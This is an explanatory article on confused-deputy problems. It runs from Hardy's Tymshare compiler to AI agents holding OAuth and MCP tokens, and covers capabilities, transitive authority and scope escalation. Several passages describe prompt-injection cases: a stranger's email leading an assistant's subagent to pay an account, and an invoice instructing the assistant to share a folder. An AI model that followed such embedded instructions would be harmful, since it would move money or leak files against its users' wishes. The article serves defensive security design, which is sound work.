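# Confused deputies and transitive privilege in chains of AI agents and tools

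## What a confused deputy is

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to carry out a request that the requester had no right to make. Nobody needs to break into the program or steal its credentials. Every permission check passes because the checks test whether the program may take an action, not who requested it. Researchers described the problem in operating systems decades before language models existed. It has returned with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, and carries them out through tools. An agent works for one person but reads text from many others, and it often holds permissions that some of them lack.

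### The compiler at Tymshare

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers could run it on their programs and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used, and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, the staff marked the compiler with a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

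SYSX also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open BILL for writing, and the operating system opened it because the compiler had its licence for SYSX. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over Tymshare's billing data, which was lost.

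Hardy could not find a line of code to blame. The compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the staff added the licence. To notice this, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, or "two masters", as he put it. It ran with the permissions of whoever used it, and its licence gave it additional permissions of its own. Its developers meant it to use the licence for the statistics and the user's permissions for the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only a file name, so the compiler could not specify which authority it was using, and the system granted the request if either was sufficient.

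Alan Karp, a longtime researcher in this field, defined the term in Miller's 2026 mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else."

### Why the obvious repairs fail

Hardy considered several ways the compiler could check a file name before using it. Refusing every file outside the user's own directory would block a useful service, since people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. The original programmer could not have made the compiler refuse files in SYSX, because the name SYSX did not exist yet, and this rule would also turn away a user with legitimate access to that directory. Refusing BILL by name would protect only one of several sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

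For a while, Tymshare's staff instead adjusted the operating system's rules. Each clause that let programs open more files created security holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

A better attempt was a new system call to "switch hats". The compiler could use it to tell the system that it was now acting on the user's authority, and a request for BILL would then fail. This fixed the case at hand, but it soon became clear that some applications needed more than two hats, that programs held authority over things other than files, and that the changes could not be confined to one part of the system.

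Access lists are the most familiar candidate, and Hardy left it as an exercise for the reader to show that they fail too. An access list records which principals may use a file. A principal is a person or program to which a system can give permissions; Saltzer and Schroeder call it the unit of accountability in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Suppose Tymshare had dropped the licence and put the compiler on the list for STAT alone. BILL would be safe, but a user could still name STAT as the debugging file. The list would allow the compiler to write to STAT, and the compiler would overwrite the statistics as it had the billing data. Tyler Close's *ACLs don't* argues more generally that with more than two principals, access lists cannot produce correct decisions, because the necessary information is lost when one program passes a message to the next.

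Replacing a licence for the whole directory with permission for one file applies least privilege, the principle that every program should run with only the permissions its task requires. Karp holds that least privilege solves other problems and has nothing to do with confused deputies. He is right about the mechanism, since a compiler with access to STAT alone is still a confused deputy. But he is too dismissive of the damage, because with the narrower permission Tymshare would have lost some usage statistics instead of its billing records.

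The compiler could also check whether the user may write to the file. Karp objects that a deputy often should not know what permissions a requester holds, and that in some settings, such as American health care, telling it could break the law. The compiler would also have to skip the check when it writes statistics on its own behalf, so it would again need a way to distinguish its two purposes.

### Joining the name to the permission

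Hardy's solution was what computer scientists now call an object capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. Habitat Chronicles (2017) quotes his maxim for this, "don't separate designation from authority". The compiler would start with a reference to STAT, and a user who wanted debugging output would give it a reference to the file where that output should go. The compiler would use the first reference to write statistics and the second to write debugging text, without using file names or looking up permissions. A user without access to BILL would have no reference to it, so he couldn't make the compiler write there even if he knew the file's name.

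The compiler instead had ambient authority, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, supplied this standard term and compares the arrangement to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone who is allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program names a file without presenting a credential, and the system grants or refuses the request.

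Miller and colleagues point out that giving a program separate keys is not enough. If the program tries every key it has, it can still open BILL for the wrong person. It has to keep track of what each key is for, which it can do only if each key arrives with the request it belongs to. Object capabilities work this way by design, because the same act makes a request and supplies the permission for it.

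Hardy reported that his fears about the overhead of capabilities had been mistaken. He said the capability systems his group built were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, because one mechanism replaced many. He was describing his own company's product, the KeyKOS operating system, so the comparison deserves some caution. He also warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes had the drawbacks of both.

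A later formal study by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, narrowed his claim. It defines a program as free of such attacks if, for every location the attacker would like to overwrite, either the attacker cannot affect what ends up there or the attacker could have written the same value directly. Capabilities stop the attack on the compiler, but they do not help when the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences only the value it writes. The simplest case is a web server that copies a visitor's text into a database the visitor cannot write to directly.

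This is not a confused deputy by Karp's definition, because the visitor doesn't designate anything. Rajani and colleagues count it as one because the result is the same as in other cases, where someone without permission to change protected data gets it changed. They propose labeling each value with the least trusted party that influenced it, and blocking the write when that party isn't trusted enough to change the data. A designer still has to exempt some code by hand, because some of this influence is legitimate. For example, a customer of the Tymshare compiler properly affects the bill by submitting a longer program.

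### The same problem in an AI agent

Suppose a small firm gives an AI assistant access to the office mailbox and a payment service. An employee asks the assistant to summarize the week's invoices.

The assistant is an agent that acts by calling tools, which are functions that do things like read a message or send a payment. A connector is software that links the agent to an outside service and usually holds a credential for that service. The credential is often an access token, which a program presents to a service to show what it is allowed to do there. Many connectors are MCP servers, programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application around the model fetches the tools of all connected servers and combines them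 into a single registry for the model, although an application with many servers can load them gradually. The tool that reads strangers' mail and the tool that moves money may therefore appear side by side in the firm's assistant.

One of the week's messages comes from a stranger and contains a sentence telling the assistant to pay a certain account. If the assistant follows it, that is a prompt injection, which is text in an agent's reading material that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces how such a case can run. The assistant hands the payment to a subagent, an agent that receives part of a task from another agent, without passing on the restriction that the job was only to read. The subagent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service can verify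 who is calling, but it cannot detect that the request originated in an email.

This case closely parallels Tymshare's. The stranger, like the user who typed BILL, names a target he has no right to touch. The connector's token plays the same role as the home files license. It is ambient in the same sense, because it applies to every call to the payment tool, and the call itself specifies only a payee and an amount.

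The person making the improper request can also be the agent's own user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show all salaries. The 2026 paper writes R for the set of permitted pairs of principal and resource, and finds a confused deputy where

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it answers the employee's question. The formula covers this case but is too narrow as a general test. If the employee who asked for the invoice summary is also allowed to make payments, both pairs are in R, even though a stranger chose the payee. Catching that case requires knowing whose wish the call carries out, which the Tymshare system had no way to record.

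### How agents differ from the compiler

Surapani and colleagues name three differences, and each makes Hardy's problem harder.

The compiler ran fixed code, so a reader could in principle have found every place where it wrote a file. An agent cannot be checked this way, because its choice of the next call is probabilistic and depends on whatever text is in its prompt. Surapani and colleagues grant that training is useful because it can make improper calls rarer. But they conclude that a model's choice should count as an input to the authorization decision, which another component must make.

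Authority in an agent system is also spread over many parties. At Tymshare there were a user, a compiler and one operating system that could see both. The firm's assistant involves the employee, the firm that configured it, a main agent, a subagent, and the mail and payment services, and several of these parties hold their own credentials. Hardy found that some applications needed to act under more than two authorities even on a single machine. In the assistant's case, no single component can see all the authorities involved, and the payment service may receive only the token.

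The last difference is that hostile requests reach a language model as part of the content it reads. Tymshare's user put a file name in the slot meant for one, so the compiler's code could at least treat that string as the user's. A language model receives its instructions and a stranger's email in one stream of text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current models have no internal boundary between the two. He calls them "inherently confusable" deputies because engineers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only make a model's confusion less likely and less damaging. He cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. An assistant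 that reads strangers' mail would then have no payment tool, so it couldn't pay genuine invoices that arrive by mail, which may be why the firm wanted it.

Object capabilities would help with part of this. A subagent that holds only a reference for reading the inbox cannot pay anyone, whatever the inbox contains. Surapani and colleagues go further and claim that the confused deputy cannot arise under a strict capability discipline, though they found no agent framework that enforces one from end to end. The result of Rajani and colleagues suggests that this claim is too strong. If the firm wants its invoices paid, the assistant must hold the payment reference, and an email must be able to supply the payee and the amount.

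A similar limit applies to leaks. *DelegateGuard* (2026) presents a system that issues capabilities to agents for a stated purpose, and proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can see. If the assistant may write to a supplier, it can send that supplier the firm's bank balance, and only a check on the message's contents would stop it.

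## Why effective authority exceeds what was granted

An agent's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through tools and other agents. Administrators usually start by checking its explicit grants, the permissions recorded as given to it. These leave out its transitive reach, which is what it can do only by asking a tool or another agent with permissions of its own. In a chain of tools and subagents, transitive reach can be most of an agent's effective authority.

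### Permission and authority

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) distinguishes permission from authority, which people often confuse. A program's permissions are what the access rules let it do to an object directly. Its authority also includes what it can cause through permitted interactions with other programs. In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to the Unix password file. Bob does not, but he has permission to talk to Alice, who writes whatever text he asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, although neither of them breaks a rule and he is not on the file's access list.

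Bob's authority depends on the arrangement of permissions and on Alice's behavior. An administrator can look up the permissions, but to predict Alice's behavior he would have to know what she does with every possible request. If Alice is a language model, he cannot work that out from her code.

Miller's answer is to calculate upper bounds. Current permissions are trivial to check but unsafe to rely on, because they reveal nothing about indirect access. Eventual authority, meaning everything Bob will actually be able to cause, is the right quantity, but in general nobody can compute it. Two larger sets contain it:

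eventual authority ⊆ behavior-based bound ⊆ topology-based bound

The topology-based bound uses only the arrangement of permissions and assumes that every party might do anything it can. The behavior-based bound also uses what is known about some of the programs, so it can be smaller. Bob cannot cause an action that falls outside either bound, but he may or may not be able to cause one that falls inside both. In *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of these notions for a small programming language.

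How a program receives its arguments also affects how much authority it needs. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program receives two file names, and because the user could name any file, `cp` needs all of the user's authority over files. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other authority. Today's systems still run `cat` with all the user's authority, but they could remove most of it without breaking the command. An agent's file tool that accepts a path as text is like `cp` in that it needs authority over every file it might be asked to open.

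The comparison shows that the principle of least privilege is ambiguous, since it could mean least permission or least authority. Miller says the difference is enormous. An agent with very few permissions can still have a great deal of authority if one of them lets it call a powerful tool.

### Whether a right can leak

Permissions also change over time, so a complete analysis has to include who might acquire them later. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies this question using a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command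 lets a file's owner give a friend the right to read it.

Their safety question is whether some sequence of commands could give a particular right to a subject that should not get it. They proved that this question is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every such system. The commands can make the table simulate any computer program, with the right leaking exactly when that program reaches a chosen state. A general safety checker could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program.

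The result does not rule out proofs about particular systems. Harrison and colleagues compared it to a known result about programming-language grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people still prove particular grammars unambiguous. They also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, but conceded that such systems are "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

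A more useful exception appeared in the same year. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with a system in which an algorithm can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size. Theirs is the take-grant model, which draws subjects and objects as points and rights as labeled arrows between them. It has four rules:

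- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over another party can copy any right that party holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over another party can give it any right the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can make a new object and receive rights to it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights it holds.

Rights spread only along existing take and grant arrows, so answering the safety question means searching for a suitable path. The search stays fast even if subjects can create any number of new objects.

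The two results differ because they assume different rules for changing permissions, and a designer chooses those rules. If agents can run arbitrary conditional commands that create accounts and edit permissions, no general method can determine where a right will end up. If the set of parties were fixed, the permission table would have finitely many states and a program could in principle check them all, but the set can keep growing when agents start new subagents. If rights can move only along existing connections, a graph search can determine where they will end up.

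Object-capability systems follow the stricter rule. As Miller and colleagues explain, Alice can give Bob a reference to Carol only if she already has references to both. A group of programs with no connection to the rest of the system therefore stays isolated. For a firm deploying agents, this is a reason to withhold tools that edit permissions from the agents, or to limit those tools to a few fixed operations. The search still covers only the connections in the graph, so a negative result would be unreliable if the graph left out a shared folder.

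### A worked example

Suppose the firm with the invoice assistant becomes more cautious and moves the payment tool from the assistant to a bookkeeping subagent. The firm has five resources: an invoice folder, an inbox, a supplier ledger, a bank account and a payroll file.

| Party | What it may use directly |
|---|---|
| Assistant | Invoice folder, mail tool, subagent |
| Mail tool | Inbox |
| Subagent | Supplier ledger, payment tool |
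| Payment tool | Bank account |

The first row is the assistant's explicit grants. To find its effective authority, start with that row, add whatever the newly reached parties can use, and repeat until nothing changes:

1. The assistant starts with the invoice folder, the mail tool and the subagent.
2. The mail tool adds the inbox. The subagent adds the supplier ledger and the payment tool.
3. The payment tool adds the bank account.
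4. The bank account adds nothing, so the search ends.

The assistant has explicit grants for three items, only one of which is a resource. Its effective authority covers seven items, including four of the five resources. The four additional items are its transitive reach, made up of the inbox, the ledger, the payment tool and the bank account.

The assistant cannot reach the payroll file because none of these parties can open it. Suppose an administrator later lets the payment tool read that file to pay salaries. The assistant's own row does not change, but the assistant can now reach all five resources. A reviewer who checks only the assistant's grants will miss this change.

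This calculation gives Miller's topology-based bound, which assumes that each party does whatever it is asked. Knowing how the tools behave can tighten this bound. If the payment tool pays only suppliers on the ledger, the assistant can have suppliers paid but not strangers. But if the subagent can edit the ledger, the assistant could ask it to add a stranger and then request the payment.

The same calculation can help locate possible confused deputies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives a three-part condition: the user lacks access to a resource, the agent has access, and the agent uses that access at the user's request. Suppose an employee may open the invoice folder and the inbox but not the other resources. With the original grants, she could misuse the assistant to reach the ledger and the bank account. A check of direct permissions would miss both, because the assistant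 has no direct permission for either. In a chain of agents, the agent's access in this condition therefore has to mean its effective authority.

The first part cannot be judged by direct access alone. A customer who pays through a bank's website has no direct access to the bank's database, and the website does, but the payment does not make the website a confused deputy. The rules therefore have to record what each user may have a service do on her behalf, as well as what she may access directly. A permission graph cannot settle the third part, which depends on whose request led to a particular action. The framework represents this with a function that identifies which inputs the agent followed as instructions, and treats the function as an ideal that real systems can only approximate.

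### Actions that need several parties

Suppose the bank releases a payment only if it receives both a request from the payment tool and an approval code. The search above would count the bank account as reachable as soon as it reached the payment tool, which overstates what the assistant can do without the code. Deleting the arrow from the tool to the account would understate what the assistant can do if it can also get the code.

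This rule requires a hypergraph, whose edges can start from a set of parties, because each arrow in an ordinary graph starts from only one. Here one edge runs from the payment tool and the approval code together to the bank account, and the search follows it only after reaching both. If the bank sends the code to the accountant's phone, the assistant reaches three of the five resources. If the bank emails the code to the shared inbox instead, the mail tool can read it and the assistant reaches four again.

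Checking agents one at a time can also miss what they could do together. If one agent can request payments and another can read the codes that payments require, neither can pay alone, but the two can pay together. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, therefore ask which groups can cause a given action. They call a group sufficient if it can cause the action without needing a decision from anyone outside it. A sufficient group is minimal if no smaller group within it is sufficient. If a minimal group has only one member, that member can cause the action alone.

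Wu and colleagues count parties under common control as one, so two approvals add no protection if the same administrator manages both. Their analysis also covers exceptional routes, such as software updates, credential recovery and emergency overrides. In a protocol from their own company, Havenlon, the ordinary route requires five independently controlled parties, but a route that starts by replacing a certificate requires only three. They worked from the protocol's source material and did not determine whether a deployed system would have further routes around the controls.

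Listing every minimal group can take a lot of computation. If an action needs any three of ten approvers, there are 120 such groups. Checking whether one particular group can cause the action is much easier because it takes only the search described above.

### What changes after a revocation

A reachability search describes access at one moment. If the owner of a resource has granted access to two agents, a and b, both have access whether or not a has also granted access to b. But if the owner then revokes its own grant to b, b loses access unless a has also granted it.

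A fuller record, showing who can reach whom, would distinguish these cases, because a reaches b only in the second. In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that even this record is insufficient. Suppose o grants access to a, and a grants it to b. Adding a direct grant from o to b does not change who can reach whom. But if a revokes its grant, b keeps access only if the direct grant exists.

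Their proof extends this to a chain of N parties after the owner. The chain already fixes who can reach whom, and it leaves room for N(N−1)/2 optional shortcuts that do not change this. To test for a shortcut, one revokes every other grant to the party at its end and checks whether that party still has access. At least

2^(N(N−1)/2)

different histories therefore look the same today but call for different decisions later. With ten parties, that is about 35 trillion.

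Telling 35 trillion cases apart takes only 45 bits. Recording every direct grant of one right among ten parties and an owner takes about 100 bits. Systems can easily store this record, and it is a mistake to keep only a list of current permissions. Allowing each party only one grantor would shrink the record further, but then nobody could have a second source of access.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could make these decisions. They built pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a revocation. Four open-weight models received a short extract of the events, and each got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When the researchers added a trusted "allow" or "deny" decision, the models got 15 or 16 pairs right. The extracts could omit the decisive grant, so the low scores alone do not show poor reasoning. But models also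 answered wrongly when given memories that had passed the researchers' tests for sufficient information. It therefore seems safer to let ordinary software keep the record of grants and make the decision.

Object capabilities offer a simpler way to revoke access that someone has passed on. In the scheme Miller and colleagues describe, Alice gives Bob a reference to a forwarder, a small program that relays his messages to Carol. When Alice switches the forwarder off, Bob loses access, and so does everyone he passed the reference to. Anyone with a separate reference to Carol keeps it, so Alice still needs to know what other grants exist.

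### How far object capabilities help

Capabilities shorten these chains of authority. They also stop explicit designation, in which the attacker supplies the reference, because he cannot hand over one he was unable to obtain. But Rajani and colleagues showed that capabilities do not help when the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker only influences how it is used, which they call implicit designation.

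Implicit influence can be very slight. In one of their examples, the attacker controls a yes-or-no value that determines whether a deputy writes 41 or 42 to a protected location. The attacker supplies neither the location nor the number. Similarly, an email might lead the assistant to approve an invoice it would otherwise reject, without supplying the payee or the amount.

Rajani and colleagues did find conditions under which capabilities prevent all confused deputy attacks. No trusted component may hold, in its code or initial memory, a reference to a location that the attacker wants to change but cannot change on his own. This rule does not apply to code that the designer deliberately exempts. Under these conditions, no trusted component ever obtains such a reference, so none can write to the location. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their language useless for almost all practical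 purposes. The firm's payment tool breaks the rule because it has access to the bank account, which it needs to pay anyone.

They analyzed two versions of their alternative, which labels each value with the least trusted party that influenced it. The lighter version tracks only the data used to compute a value. It needs weaker conditions than capabilities do, but it misses the choice between 41 and 42 because the program never copies the attacker's value. The full version also tracks the data behind each choice the program makes. They proved that, outside exempted code, it prevents every attack that fits their definition, however the program is written. But it takes more work at run time and blocks some harmless programs.

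Full tracking would be especially restrictive for a language model, since any part of its output may depend on anything in its prompt. After the assistant read one stranger's email, every later payment request would carry the stranger's low trust level, and the payment tool would have to refuse it. To pay its invoices, the firm would have to exempt some requests, such as payments to suppliers already on the ledger, and the proof would not cover those requests.

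## How OAuth gives an agent its permissions

An agent usually gets access to an online service through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use part of someone's account without learning the password. Without OAuth, a person who wants a budgeting program to read her bank transactions has to give it her bank password. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) point out in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* that the program then gets far more access than it needs. She can cut it off only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other program that uses it. With OAuth, the program receives an access token that covers certain operations for a limited time.

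The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth for servers that agents reach over the web. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP's software libraries had passed 400 million by July 2026, so the protocol's token rules affect many agents.

### From a refused request to a working token

Suppose the firm with the invoice assistant keeps its invoices in an online file store, which offers them to agents through an MCP server. OAuth involves four parties:

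- **Resource owner:** whoever can grant access to the files, here an employee.
- **Client:** the program that requests access, here the application that runs the assistant.
- **Resource server:** the service that holds the files and checks tokens, here the MCP server.
- **Authorization server:** the service that logs the employee in, obtains her approval and issues tokens. The file store may run it, or the firm may.

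*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) compares the authorization server to a passport office, which issues a document, and the resource server to a bouncer, who still decides whether to let the holder in.

The authorization-code flow takes the client from having no token to having one that works:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with the status code 401. The refusal gives the address of a metadata document and should also list the scopes the client needs, which are labels for classes of permitted operations.
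2. The client downloads the document, which lists the authorization servers whose tokens the MCP server accepts. It chooses one and looks up where to send the next requests.
3. The client identifies itself, for example with a web address that leads to a description of the client. This works even if the client and the authorization server have had no earlier contact.
4. The client generates a random secret and opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. The request contains the scopes it wants, the address of the MCP server and a hash of the secret.
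5. The employee logs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a temporary code.
6. The client sends the code and the secret to the authorization server. If the secret matches the hash, the authorization server returns an access token and sometimes a refresh token.
7. The client repeats its original request with the access token, and the MCP server checks the token and returns the files.

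The employee's password goes only to the authorization server. A thief who intercepts the code cannot use it without the secret. But the secret does not help if an attacker runs one of the authorization servers that the client uses, because the attacker can trick the client into sending him both the code and the secret. The July 2026 revision therefore requires the client to check the issuer's name, if the response in step 5 contains one, against the name it recorded earlier. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this among the revision's minor changes. Authorization servers should include the name but do not have to, and the check gives no protection when an honest server leaves it out.

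The employee gives her approval once, in step 5. As Dissanayaka notes, the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later, in ways she never imagined. OAuth can confirm that her grant is still valid, but not whether she would want a particular call.

### What scopes, audiences and refresh tokens limit

A scope limits the kinds of operation a token permits. A token with only `files:read` should not let the assistant change a file. OAuth itself defines no scopes. Hardt and colleagues let each authorization server choose the names and meanings of its scopes, and make the resource server responsible for enforcing them. How narrow a scope is therefore depends on its designer. If `files:write` covers every file the employee can edit, it resembles the Tymshare compiler's licence to write anywhere in its directory. The scope also doesn't limit whose instructions the agent follows, so the resource server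 will accept a change that a stranger's email prompted.

A token's audience names the service for which the authorization server issued it, so it limits where the token works but not who can present it there. Ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, so a thief could use a stolen token at the file store until it expired. Hardt and colleagues describe sender-constrained tokens, which work only for a client that can prove it holds a particular cryptographic key. This stops a thief who has only the token, but not an attacker who misleads the agent, because the agent's own client then makes the request with the right key.

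A refresh token lets the client obtain new access tokens without asking the employee again. The client sends it only to the authorization server, and cannot use it to obtain scopes beyond those she approved. The agent's access can last much longer than a single access token, which may expire after an hour while the refresh token remains valid for months. Hardt and colleagues leave the refresh token's lifetime to the authorization server, and mention the option of extending it as long as the client uses the token at least once every seven days. An agent that runs daily would then keep its access until someone revoked it.

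A refresh token may also cover more scopes than the access token issued with it. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves three scopes: reading her profile, reading payments and making payments. The first access token covers only her profile, but the refresh token covers all three. When the client later needs to make a payment, it exchanges the refresh token for an access token with that scope, without asking the user again. Limiting the first access token reduces the harm if it is stolen. It would do little against a prompt injection that leads the agent to make a payment, since the client could fetch the payment token automatically.

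Two OAuth drafts that Parecki co-wrote set different defaults for a client that refreshes its access token without naming any scopes. The main OAuth draft treats this as a request for everything the user originally granted. The newer draft gives the client the same scopes as its previous access token. The newer rule is safer for agents, because a client whose previous token covered only a profile won't receive permission to make payments by leaving out the scope parameter.

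### Whose permissions decide the outcome

An agent can use its own token, one that its user approved, or a shared one that belongs to its developer. Two requests show how these arrangements differ. In the first, an intern who isn't allowed to open the salary file asks the agent what everyone earns. In the second, a manager who is allowed to share the invoice folder asks for a summary of the invoices, and one invoice contains text telling the agent to share the folder with an outside address.

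If the agent has its own service account, it can do whatever that account is permitted to do. The firm sets these permissions in advance. The client logs in as itself and receives a token without involving any employee. Hardt and colleagues call this the client credentials grant. If the account can read the salary file, the intern gets his answer. But the firm can give the account fewer permissions than any employee has. If the account can only read invoices, both requests fail.

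If the agent uses a token that the current user approved, the user's own permissions and the token's scopes both matter:

permitted operations = what the user may do ∩ what the scopes cover

The intern's request fails if the server checks his rights to the file as well as the token's scopes. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists relying on scopes alone as a common mistake. The manager's request can still cause harm. She is allowed to share the folder, so if her token includes a sharing scope, the assistant can carry out the instructions in the invoice.

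In the third arrangement, the person who built the agent connects it to the file store with her own account, and everyone who uses the agent shares that credential. Her permissions therefore determine what every user can reach through the agent. If she works in payroll, the intern can learn the salaries. If she moves to a job with wider access, every user gains that access too. The file store receives only her identity, so it can't block the intern or record that he made the request.

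Microsoft's *MCP02* warns that MCP servers often run as shared services for many users, and that their permissions tend to grow as developers add features but rarely shrink when developers remove features. OWASP's *MCP02:2025*, guidance from a software security nonprofit, treats accounts shared across teams or sessions as a sign of vulnerability. A shared credential is safe only if the agent's own software reliably checks what each user may do, so that software has to duplicate the access rules the file store already has.

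The user's token is therefore the better default for an assistant that many employees use, because the service can apply each employee's own permissions. A service account suits a job that runs without a user, such as a nightly backup, as long as the account's permissions are narrow. A shared personal credential is easy to set up but has few other advantages.

### Binding a token to one MCP server

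The firm's file store and mail service may both accept tokens from the same authorization server. If neither checked the audience, a dishonest mail server could take the token the assistant sent it and use it to open files.

The Model Context Protocol's authorization specification defends against this in two ways. First, the client must name the MCP server in a `resource` parameter, for example `https://mcp.example.com`, both when it asks for the employee's approval and when it exchanges the code for a token. The authorization server can then record that address as the token's audience. Second, the MCP server must check the audience of each token it receives and reject any token that wasn't issued for it. The file store would therefore reject a token issued for the mail server.

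Clients must send the parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that tokens are bound to their audience only when the authorization server does support it. If a token has no recorded audience, the MCP server must still verify in some other way that the token was meant for it.

Even when both parts work, they protect only the connection between the client and the MCP server. A server that calls another service must not forward the client's token. It must obtain a second one, and it can become a confused deputy when it uses that token.

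### Two rules that enlarge the grant

A client has to decide which scopes to request in step 4. If the MCP server listed scopes in its refusal, the client should request those. Otherwise, it should request every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list in the server's metadata document. If that list is also missing, the client leaves the scopes out, and the authorization server applies a default or rejects the request.

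According to the protocol's security guidance, the client falls back on the whole list because it has to work with all kinds of MCP servers and usually cannot know which scopes a task will require. Requesting them all leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user, and avoids later prompts. Under the specification, the list is meant to contain only the minimum scopes needed for basic functions.

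But the client cannot check whether the server's developer followed that intention. The same guidance describes an attack in which a developer listed every scope the server had, a client requested them all, and an attacker who stole the token gained access to files, databases and administrative functions. The guidance maintains that requesting the whole list follows the principle of least privilege, but that is true only if the list is short. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) warns that people who see a long set of scopes may approve it without understanding what it allows. The official C# library for Model Context Protocol lets a developer filter the list before the client sends it, so a developer who knows the application's tasks can make it request fewer scopes.

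The second rule applies when a client tries an operation that its token does not cover. The MCP server should refuse with status code 403 and list the scopes that the operation needs. The client can then go through step-up authorization, in which it asks the employee for a new token with both the scopes it requested before and those listed in the refusal.

In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally, an engineer at the software company WunderGraph, describes running into the problem that this rule solves. He gave each tool on an MCP server its own scope and tested the server with an example client from the official TypeScript library. The client started with permission to read employee records. When it tried to change one, the server refused and listed the scope for writing. The client requested only that scope and received a token that allowed writing but no longer allowed reading. The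 next request needed the reading scope, so the client replaced the writing scope with it. This repeated in an endless loop, and the browser opened for approval each time.

The specification at the time called for the server to list the client's existing scopes along with the new one. Soormally argued that the server should list only what the operation needs and that the client should keep track of the rest. The July 2026 text takes this approach. Servers do not need to record each client's scopes, and clients keep the permissions they already had.

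### A session with three tasks

Suppose the employee gives the assistant three tasks. The first two scopes below come from examples in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, and `files:share` is invented.

| Task | Scope the server lists in its refusal | Scopes the client then requests |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the invoices | `files:read` | `files:read` |
| Save the summary as a new file | `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` |
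| Share the folder with the accountant | `files:share` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:share` |

If the employee approves each request, the assistant ends the session with three scopes. If it then repeats the three tasks every week for four weeks and its refresh token remains valid, it needs three authorization requests in total. A client that replaced its scopes each time would need twelve, one each time it performed a task. Someone who faces twelve prompts for routine work may well stop reading them, so the union rule has a security benefit as well as a practical one.

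When the assistant returns to the first task, summarizing invoices, it still needs only `files:read`, but the token now also permits writing and sharing. If an invoice contains an instruction to share the folder with a stranger and the assistant follows it, the server will accept the call without prompting the employee. The first time the assistant did this task, the server would have refused the same call, and the employee would have seen an unexpected request for permission to share files.

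The step-up flow does not remove scopes when a task ends. The union also includes scopes that the client requested but the employee did not grant. If she refuses `files:share`, a client that follows the rule literally will request it again the next time it needs another scope. The security guidance advises clients to remember recent refusals, although mainly to prevent repeated prompts.

Servers can enlarge the grant further. The guidance recommends that a server list related scopes that clients often need together, and also allows it to list any it expects the client to need soon. This is hard to reconcile with its warning against bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts. In the session above, if the server had listed `files:share` when the assistant first tried to save a file, it would have avoided one prompt but given the assistant permission to share files before anyone asked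 it to share one.

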